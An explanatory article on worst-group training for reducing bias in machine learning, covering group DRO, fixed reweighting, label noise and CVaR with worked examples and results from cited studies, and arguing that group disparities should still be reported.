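# Reducing bias through worst-group training, and why group disparities should still be reported

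## Why does training on average error fail some groups?

A machine learning model is a rule for making predictions about new cases. Training adjusts the numbers in the rule, called parameters, to fit past examples. Lenders use models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to look for disease in X-rays. Researchers call a model biased when it works worse, or gives worse outcomes, for some groups of people than for others. A group is any set of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex or language. Speech recognition is a standard example. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) observe that the best recognisers of the time had high accuracy overall but systematically high error on minority accents.

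Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of remedies for bias that instead minimises error on the worst-off group, or on whichever sufficiently large part of the population has the highest error.

### Average loss and group loss

A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, for instance the squared distance between the predicted and the true value. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that give the smallest mean penalty over all n examples z₁, …, zₙ:

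L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a plainer one is average-loss training. Now suppose that each example carries a group label, a record of which group the person belongs to. If group k has nₖ members, its group loss is the same mean over those members alone:

Lₖ(θ) = (1/nₖ) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ), summing over the members of group k

When every person belongs to exactly one group, the average loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, and the weights are the groups' shares of the data:

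L(θ) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Lₖ(θ)

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects training. A model learns in small steps that follow the slope of the average loss. That slope is the average of the groups' own slopes, weighted by each group's share of the examples, so a group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight at every step. The paper studies the automated scoring of school science answers in California. Of the answers from pupils still learning English, 3.76% were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. The other pupils' writing almost entirely determined where the model drew the line for a high score, and the model tended to mark good answers by English learners too low.

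### One number for a hundred people

A small example makes the conflict exact. Take a hundred people, ninety with a true value of 0 and ten with a true value of 1. The model has to predict a single number θ for everyone, under squared loss. The majority's group loss is θ², the minority's is (1 − θ)², and the average is

L(θ) = 0.9 θ² + 0.1 (1 − θ)²

The slope of this curve is 2θ − 0.2, which is zero at θ = 0.1. At that point, each minority member is nine times as far from the prediction as each majority member, and so contributes nine times as much to the slope, with the opposite sign. Since there are nine times as many majority members, the two groups' contributions cancel.

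The worst-group loss is the highest loss of any group, maxₖ Lₖ(θ). Below θ = 0.5 the minority has the higher loss, and above it the majority does, so the worst-group loss is smallest at θ = 0.5.

| Aim of training | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

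Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.24 for each of the ninety people and lowers it by 0.56 for each of the ten. The average loss nearly triples. Arithmetic alone can't show that either answer is correct. Hashimoto and colleagues defend the worst-group aim by citing the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which the best arrangement is the one where the worst-off group fares best.

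More data of the same kind would not help, because the model must still predict one number for two groups that need different numbers. With 90,000 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, average-loss training still gives 0.1. If the model had a feature that distinguished the groups, it could predict 0 for one and 1 for the other, and both losses would be zero. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that a restricted class of models can produce a disparity even from ideal data.

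Under absolute error, average-loss training would instead set θ to 0, the majority's value, and the minority would have no influence on the answer. Hashimoto and colleagues study both losses in a similar toy problem, with two groups of equal size at −1 and +1. Squared loss puts the prediction at 0, which is fair to both. They then let users quit at a rate that depends on each user's loss, and retrain the model on whoever remains. For one plausible quitting rule, any small imbalance between the groups grows, and the only predictions besides 0 that retraining leaves unchanged are the two group means. Average-loss training can therefore make a group small, as well as neglect one that already is. In a simulated classification task that also began fair, one of the two groups had almost disappeared from the data after 500 rounds.

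### Measures of disparity

A disparity, or group gap, is the difference between groups in a stated measure. In the example with a hundred people, the gap in loss at θ = 0.1 is 0.80. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, researchers more often compare rates. Ŷ denotes the model's decision, Y the true outcome and A the group.

Demographic parity holds when every group a has the same selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a). The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. US employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest.

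Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match, and this can happen without any intent when there is little training data on one of the groups. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, a perfect predictor violates it. Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people with the same true outcome. It requires

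P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 this is the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay and who get the loan. With y = 0 it is the false positive rate. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, turns the definition into one number by taking the larger of two gaps:

equalised-odds gap = max { max TPR − min TPR, max FPR − min FPR }

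where TPR and FPR are the two rates and each maximum or minimum runs over the groups. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, asks only for equal true positive rates.

Tomar also uses worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group, not a gap between groups. Two models can have the same worst-group accuracy even if the group with the lowest accuracy differs between them.

These measures can give very different results. In the example, everyone receives the same prediction, so any cut-off selects everyone or no one. Demographic parity therefore holds at every value of θ, even at θ = 0.1, where the minority's loss is 81 times the majority's. Equalised odds is undefined there because nobody in the majority has a true value of 1.

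### Small numbers are not the only cause

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, directly tested whether groups do badly because they are under-represented, as the argument so far suggests, and mostly did not find this effect. They removed the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets in stages, but kept it in the test data. In a separate experiment, they left the group in but falsified its records by changing positive outcomes to negative ones. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten runs.

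| Data and groups | Original data | Group removed from training | All its positive outcomes falsified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Crime (local crime rate), race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (credit), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
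| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Removing the group increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. Falsifying outcomes did far more damage. On the Adult income data, falsifying only a fifth of women's positive outcomes raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing women entirely.

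This is consistent with the weighted sum. A group with a small share has little influence on training, but that hurts the group only if it needs different predictions from everyone else. If the ten people in the example had also had a true value of 0, training could have ignored them without harming them. The result on falsified outcomes is more of a problem for worst-group training. If the records wrongly gave those ten people a 0, then θ = 0 would make every group's measured loss zero, and a developer who minimised the worst-group loss would choose θ = 0 even though it fails those ten people.

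### Measuring a gap and then constraining it

To reduce bias, developers usually choose a measure of disparity between groups, estimate the disparity from data with group labels, and then lower it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts the techniques by whether they change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's outputs afterwards.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, give a clean version of the kind that acts on training. For demographic parity, the problem is to

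minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ c for every group a

where c is the gap the developer will tolerate. Their algorithm attaches a price to each constraint and adds the priced violations to the error. It then alternates between two steps, raising the price of whatever constraints the current model violates and fitting a new model at the new prices, until neither step gains more than a set tolerance. The output is a random mixture of the models found along the way. The rates come from a sample, so the method also allows some slack for sampling error.

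In the example of the hundred people, the gap in loss between the two groups is (1 − θ)² − θ² = 1 − 2θ for θ up to 0.5. If we add a penalty on that gap with weight λ, training minimises L(θ) + λ(1 − 2θ), and the solution is θ = 0.1 + λ. A weight of 0.3 gives θ = 0.4, group losses of 0.16 and 0.36, and an average loss of 0.18. Any weight of 0.4 or more holds θ at 0.5, where the gap is zero. This is also the worst-group optimum in this example, but the two solutions can differ in other cases. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that equalising errors can mean raising one group's error without lowering anyone else's.

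Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its outputs, choosing a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes partly at random, so that the true and false positive rates match across groups. Their method needs each person's group when the decision is made, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' method needs it only during training.

Either way, somebody needs group labels, which are often unavailable. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies, and almost all of them said access to such data was a significant barrier. Many companies never ask for it, and many users decline to answer. US law also bars lenders, with some exceptions, from asking credit applicants about race, religion or sex. Where labels exist, they may cover too few people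 for a stable estimate, so Tomar leaves out any group with fewer than 25 test cases.

An organisation that can measure the gap between groups may still be unable to act on it. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in US lending. They found that many firms keep group data away from the staff who build models because they fear breaking the rule against using race in decisions. Compliance staff run the tests, often using race inferred from surname and address. One engineer said that model builders were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis behind the instruction, so they did not know what to change.

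### Two claims to test

Worst-group training seems to offer a way to reduce bias without estimating disparities, because its objective doesn't include any difference between groups. This helps little when the developer has group labels, since they can then compute each group's loss and find the disparities by subtraction. The possibility of doing this without labels is much more interesting, but also more doubtful. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) calls fairness problems largely intractable in the absence of any demographic information or assumptions. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues needs no group labels, but the developer still has to assume a lower bound on the size of the smallest group.

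The second claim is that disparities must still be reported. Because training happens inside an organisation, the people subject to the model, or a regulator acting for them, cannot see what the developer minimised. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns that investigators without accurate demographic data may struggle to establish statistical evidence of discrimination. Overall performance figures are a poor substitute because they can hide an improvement for the minority. An outsider who knew only the two models' average losses for the hundred people, 0.09 and 0.25, would conclude that the second model was worse, even though its developer had cut the minority's loss by more than two thirds.

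## How can a model be trained for its worst-off group when the groups are known?

When every training example has a group label, the standard method is group DRO. It belongs to a family of methods that address a broader concern than bias, which is that a model may be used on data unlike its training data.

### The uncertainty set

Average-loss training weights each group by its share of the training data, which can be partly accidental. In the medical example in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. A group's share depends on how often doctors ordered that combination when the data was collected, which may change.

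DRO prepares for such changes. The developer chooses an uncertainty set 𝒬, which contains the distributions of examples that the model might plausibly face. Training then looks for the parameters that do best under the least favourable distribution in the set:

minimise over θ: max { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : Q in 𝒬 }

where E_Q is the mean over examples z drawn from the distribution Q.

DRO is the same as average-loss training if 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, and it counts only the hardest example if 𝒬 contains every possible distribution. A common choice in between is a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a large ball can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic.

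### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group labels allow a narrower set. Let Pₖ be the distribution of examples in group k. Group DRO keeps each Pₖ fixed and lets only the groups' shares vary:

𝒬 = { Σₖ qₖPₖ : every qₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ qₖ = 1 }

The expected loss under such a mixture is Σₖ qₖLₖ(θ), a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Therefore

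max { Σₖ qₖLₖ(θ) : all mixtures q } = maxₖ Lₖ(θ)

and the worst mixture is always a single group. (If several groups tie for the highest loss, mixtures of them are equally bad.) In the example of the hundred people, the group losses at θ = 0.1 are 0.01 and 0.81, so a population with a minority share of q has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.80q. This is 0.09 at the actual share of 10%, 0.41 at 50% and 0.81 at 100%.

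A developer who wants protection against any change in the groups' shares should therefore train the same model as one who cares only about the worst-off group. This training does not protect against changes within a group, because it treats each group's distribution, Pₖ, as fixed.

### The algorithm

The obvious way to minimise the highest group loss is to find the worst group at every step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. In the running example, it would train only on the minority while θ is below 0.5 and only on the majority once θ is above it, and so jump back and forth. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight and changes the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

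1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and pick a random example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move θ in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

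A group with persistently high losses therefore gains weight exponentially, and the more weight it has, the more its examples move the model.

To remove the randomness from the arithmetic, we can update both groups at once using their full losses. We start at θ = 0.1 with η = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on each group. The majority's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.01 ≈ 0.505 and the minority's becomes 0.5 × e^0.81 ≈ 1.124. Dividing by their sum gives 0.31 and 0.69. The slope of the weighted loss is then 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.69 × 1.8 ≈ −1.18, so a step of size 0.1 raises θ to about 0.218. Average-loss training would have left θ unchanged, since its slope at 0.1 is zero.

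| Step | Majority weight | Minority weight | θ after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.436 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.521 |

The fourth step takes θ past 0.5. The majority now has the higher loss, so its weight starts to rise again, and the process spirals in towards θ = 0.5 with equal weights.

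For convex losses, which have a single valley like the curves in this example, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the successive values of θ approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the remaining error can therefore take four times as many steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof doesn't cover the models they later tested. The algorithm still worked well on those models and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

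### A method that failed until the models fitted worse

The tests used three datasets with spurious correlations, in which some attribute usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, which the researchers made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 photographs.
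- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photographs.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and the smallest group consists of 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first.

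Each group is a combination of the attribute and the correct answer, which gives four groups in the first two datasets and six in the third. Only CelebA's groups involve a demographic attribute. In CelebA, the four group accuracies are the true positive and true negative rates for men and for women, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the rates used to assess equalised odds.

The researchers used standard networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives accuracy on test data in per cent.

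| Data | Training | Average: average-loss | Average: group DRO | Worst group: average-loss | Worst group: group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
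| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as minimising the average loss, and was less than a point better on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but still got 23% of the worst group wrong. Its benefit was limited because both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, with at least 99% accuracy even in the worst group. If the loss on every example is close to zero, so is every group's loss, and a model that minimises the average loss also minimises the highest group loss. The models did badly on the worst group only when tested on new examples, which the training objective doesn't include.

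Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that reweighting the training examples can leave the final model unchanged. They start with a linear model that has squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change those multiples, but the parameters can still only reach points that equal their starting values plus some combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits all the examples, so every weighting that brings the training loss to zero ends up there. In a test with 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The researchers extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided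 that each example's weight also settles at some positive value.

This explains why group DRO can't help, but not why the common solution should be bad for the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied that question in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A large network can fit Waterbirds by using the background for 95% of the birds and memorising the rest. Using the bird itself would work for both groups, but if that signal is noisier, the network would have to memorise more exceptions. Training tends to favour solutions that require less memorising. In line with this, larger models did worse on the worst group even when the objective weighted all groups equally. On CelebA, the worst group's test error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the large ones. In simulated data, the harm disappeared when the researchers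 made the groups equal in size or removed the spurious feature.

They also found that in large models, throwing away majority examples worked much better than giving minority examples more weight. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues helps explain this, since the final parameters depend on which examples are in the data but not on their weights.

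Regularisation means any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One measure in the 2019 experiments was a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting. The other was early stopping, which for the image networks meant one pass through the data instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA). A network under such limits can't fit every example, so it matters which groups the objective gives most weight, as in the example with one number for a hundred people. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Most of that difference carried over to the test data, because regularised models perform more similarly on training examples and new ones. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, and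 only early stopping worked.

The gap in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 86.0% for group DRO against 6.7% for average-loss training, overstates the benefit of group DRO, because average-loss training had reached 60.0% without early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO reached 91.4% and average-loss training 63.7%. That is still a large gain, though group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

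### Extra caution for small groups

Even under the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group, against 1.0 point in the largest. A low training loss is thus a less reliable sign in a small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the group's size nₖ:

minimise over θ: maxₖ { Lₖ(θ) + C/√nₖ }

The developer has to choose the constant C. The term adds 0.134C to the loss of a group of 56 examples, and a tenth of that to the loss of a group a hundred times as large. It would have no effect in average-loss training, where it only adds a constant that doesn't depend on θ. But when training minimizes the maximum group loss, the term raises the losses of small groups more than those of large ones, so training focuses more on the small groups.

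In the running example with C = 1, the additions are 0.105 for the ninety people and 0.316 for the ten. Loss plus addition is equal for the two groups at θ ≈ 0.605, where the majority's loss is 0.37 and the minority's is 0.16. The adjustment is designed to push the minority's measured loss below the majority's, to guard against worse results on new data. The measured losses in this example are accurate by construction, so the adjustment raises the majority's loss unnecessarily.

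On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test results was more similar across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. When C was too high, the adjustment overcompensated, so small groups did better and larger ones did worse.

### Why not simply use fixed weights?

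A simpler remedy is to weight each group by the inverse of its size, so that all groups count equally, and keep those weights fixed during training. According to *Contextures* (2025), this reweighting differs from DRO only in that DRO changes the weights as training proceeds.

In the running example, minimising the loss with a minority weight of q gives θ = q, so equal weights give θ = 0.5, which happens to be the worst-group optimum. Suppose instead that the ten minority members' true values vary around 1 with a variance of 0.2. Their group loss becomes (1 − θ)² + 0.2. Equal weights still give θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority. The worst-group optimum is now θ = 0.6, where both losses are 0.36. A minority weight of 0.6 gives this optimum, but that weight can't be worked out from the groups' sizes. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable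 fixed weights always exist, though finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem.

Without convexity, there may be no suitable weights at all. A simplified version of their counterexample has two groups and three candidate models:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst-group loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a weight of w on group 1, the weighted loss is 1 − w for model A, w for model B, and 0.6 for model C. For any w, at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so C never has the lowest weighted loss, even though it is the best model for the worst-off group.

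How much does this matter in practice? The next table gives worst-group test accuracy after tuning, in per cent.

| Data | Average-loss | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI, they left the worst group slightly worse off than average-loss training did, apparently because they gave the rare group too much weight relative to the others. All of these figures depend on tuning with group-labelled validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found such tuning unreliable when the validation data contained few minority examples.

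### What training has to estimate

Group DRO estimates each group's loss rather than the gap between groups, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to measure disparity or how much of it to allow. For the same reason, training may well end with a gap.

Group DRO doesn't target the gap, but the size of the gap still affects the training. In the first step of the worked example, the ratio of the new weights was e^0.81 / e^0.01 = e^0.80, which depends only on the gap of 0.80. If both losses had been higher by the same amount, the weights would have been the same.

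Estimating only the small group's loss, rather than its gap with a larger group, also doesn't save much data. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. An accuracy estimate for a group with 56 new examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 56), or 5.3 percentage points. The gap between that group and one with 1,000 examples has a standard error of 5.5 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group, so it remains even if a developer wants only that group's loss. The training data are a worse guide than new examples because the model has already adapted to them.

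The weights can also collapse onto a single hard group when the dataset is small and the step size is large, according to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026). One of the paper's groups, women with a type of lung cancer called squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *STaR-DRO*, where the groups are nine types of statement in messages between patients and clinicians. Each training step uses only a few examples, so a group's loss can jump by chance. Standard group DRO lowered scores on the main labels by an average of 1.9 points for the three smaller of the four language models tested. Their alternative smooths each group's loss over many steps and gives extra weight only to groups whose loss stays above a baseline, without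 taking weight from the others. It improved the scores of all four models, but it changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the earlier drop in scores was due to noise.

### Allowing for uncertainty within a group

A sample of 56 photographs may not represent all waterbirds on land, so the developer can enlarge the uncertainty set to let each group's own distribution vary too. Two methods from 2025 do this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must be moved, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another.

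In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) put a Wasserstein ball around each group's data. At each step, their algorithm shifts every training example to raise its loss, with a penalty on the distance moved. It then computes group losses from the shifted examples and updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO.

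They tested it on the Adult income data, with six groups that combine race (white, black or other) with income above or below $50,000. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Mean of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss training | 54.7 | 8.2 |
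| DRO with one ball and no groups | 51.7 | 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Group DRO with a ball around each group | 71.5 | 61.3 |

Most of the improvement came from using the groups at all. The new method's further gain of 5 points is uncertain, since the reported spreads were about 6 points for it and 4 for group DRO. A single ball around all the data (second row) did even worse than average-loss training. The large groups dominate such a ball, so robustness to general changes in the data does not necessarily protect a small group.

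*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) sets the radius of each ball to ε/√nₖ, which allows for more variation in smaller groups. The C/√nₖ adjustment follows the same reasoning but adds the same amount whatever the model does, whereas a model can reduce the effect of a ball by becoming less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The method makes those changes in the network's internal representation of an image, where a small shift is more likely to be meaningful than a change to individual pixels.

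The new method was tested on datasets in which the smallest group changes between training and testing. In one version of CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training data and all wear glasses in the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this version, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary one, while the new method reached 72.1%. In a version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in testing. Group DRO scored 91.7% and the new method 93.7%. On the original datasets, the new method led group DRO by about a percentage point or less. It is therefore useful mainly when a group's members change, and even then its accuracy on CelebA dropped a lot.

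Oddly, group DRO's worst-group score was higher on the altered Waterbirds than on the original, where it was 90.6%. Jo and colleagues traced this to a known error in the dataset, which labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Correcting the labels raised the worst-group score on the original to 94.1%.

### When the group labels are wrong

Group labels can also be wrong. People misreport their group, records go out of date, and developers guess missing labels from proxies such as postcodes. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with proxy groups on CelebA. They withheld the person's sex and instead formed 64 groups from hair colour, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant features such as glasses. This kept most of the benefit of training with the right labels. Worst-group accuracy across the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right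 labels and 37.8% for average-loss training.

The running example suggests why. Suppose the records swap two of the ten minority members with two people from the majority. At θ = 0.1, the minority's recorded loss is then 0.65 instead of 0.81, and the recorded gap between groups is 0.62 instead of 0.80. Worst-group training still arrives at θ = 0.5, because the recorded losses are mixtures of the two true ones and are equal exactly where the true ones are. The answer changes only when more than half of the recorded minority are really from the majority. With six of the ten wrong, training stops at θ = 0.4, and the true minority's loss is 0.36 instead of 0.25. This robustness depends on having two groups, errors unrelated to people's true values and an optimum where the losses are equal, so it won't always hold. But the example shows that label errors too few to change the result of training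 can still distort the measured gap.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bound the error that wrong group labels can cause. They aim for equal true and false positive rates across groups rather than the lowest worst-group loss, but their main argument applies to both. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the true and recorded versions of a group are within a distance γ of each other, the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most γ between them. If the errors leave the group's size unchanged, γ is at most the share of its true members with a wrong label. In the example with two swaps, this share is 0.2, and the recorded loss was off by 0.16, which is within this bound. A model that satisfies a parity constraint on the recorded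 groups can therefore violate it on the true groups by up to γ.

They propose two remedies. The first applies DRO to the constraint, which must hold for every distribution within γ of each recorded group, including the true group's. The second, soft assignment, needs a small extra dataset with both true and recorded labels, from which the developer estimates what share of each recorded group belongs to each true group. The constraint must then hold for every way of assigning people to true groups that fits those shares.

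To test the remedies, the researchers randomly assigned 10% to 50% of people to the wrong group. In the Adult data, they used three racial groups and required similar true positive rates. In records of Taiwanese credit card clients, they used three education groups and required similar true and false positive rates. Training that treated the group labels as correct violated the constraints more as the share of wrong labels grew. Both remedies kept the average violation on the true groups at 0.004 or less, but overall error rose. The table gives this error in per cent.

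| Share of wrong group labels | Adult: DRO | Adult: soft assignment | Credit: DRO | Credit: soft assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15.2 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| 30% | 21.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| 40% | 20.9 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

With correct group labels, the constrained models had error rates of 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit. Soft assignment stayed close to these rates when few labels were wrong, while DRO, which uses only the overall share of wrong labels, had higher error rates even then. When half the labels were wrong, the two methods had similarly high error rates. Roughly 24% of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be wrong about 24% of the time. It would still satisfy the constraint, because every group's true positive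 rate would be zero. With half the labels wrong, Wang and colleagues could guarantee parity only with models that were barely more accurate than this one.

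## How can an unknown group be protected?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and without labels a developer can't compute any group's loss. But if the developer assumes that every group makes up at least a tenth of the population, they can compute an upper bound on every group's loss without labels and train the model to lower that bound.

### The worst-served tenth

Rank the hundred people in the running example by their loss and take the ten with the highest. No other ten people can have a higher mean loss. The mean loss over the worst-served fraction α of examples has a name from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR). If a group's share g of the population is at least α, then

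group loss ≤ mean loss over the worst-served fraction g ≤ CVaR at level α

The first inequality holds because the worst-served fraction g contains the highest losses. The second holds because widening the tail from α to g adds only people whose losses are no higher than those already in it.

The bound covers every large enough group, including combinations nobody thought to record, such as older women with a regional accent. Since losses are never negative here, the gap in loss between two such groups can't exceed the CVaR either. If the CVaR is small, a developer can therefore show that these gaps are small without having group data. If it is high, the developer can't tell whether the gaps are large, because the worst-served tenth may come from all groups equally.

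CVaR is also a form of DRO. As Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, its uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. Equivalently, no example's weight may exceed 1/α times its usual value.

In the running example with α = 0.1, the ten worst-served people are the minority when θ is below 0.5, so the CVaR is (1 − θ)². When θ is above 0.5, they are ten members of the majority, and the CVaR is θ². The CVaR therefore equals the worst-group loss at every θ and is lowest at θ = 0.5. Training finds this minimum without any information about who belongs to which group or how many groups there are.

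| α | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (average loss) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With α = 0.5, the worst-served fifty people are the ten minority members and forty of the majority, so the minority gets only a fifth of the weight. The CVaR of 0.16 does not bound the minority's loss, which is 0.64, because the minority is smaller than the assumed minimum group size of one half.

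Training doesn't have to sort people by loss, because CVaR has an equivalent form:

CVaR at level α = min over η: { η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊] }

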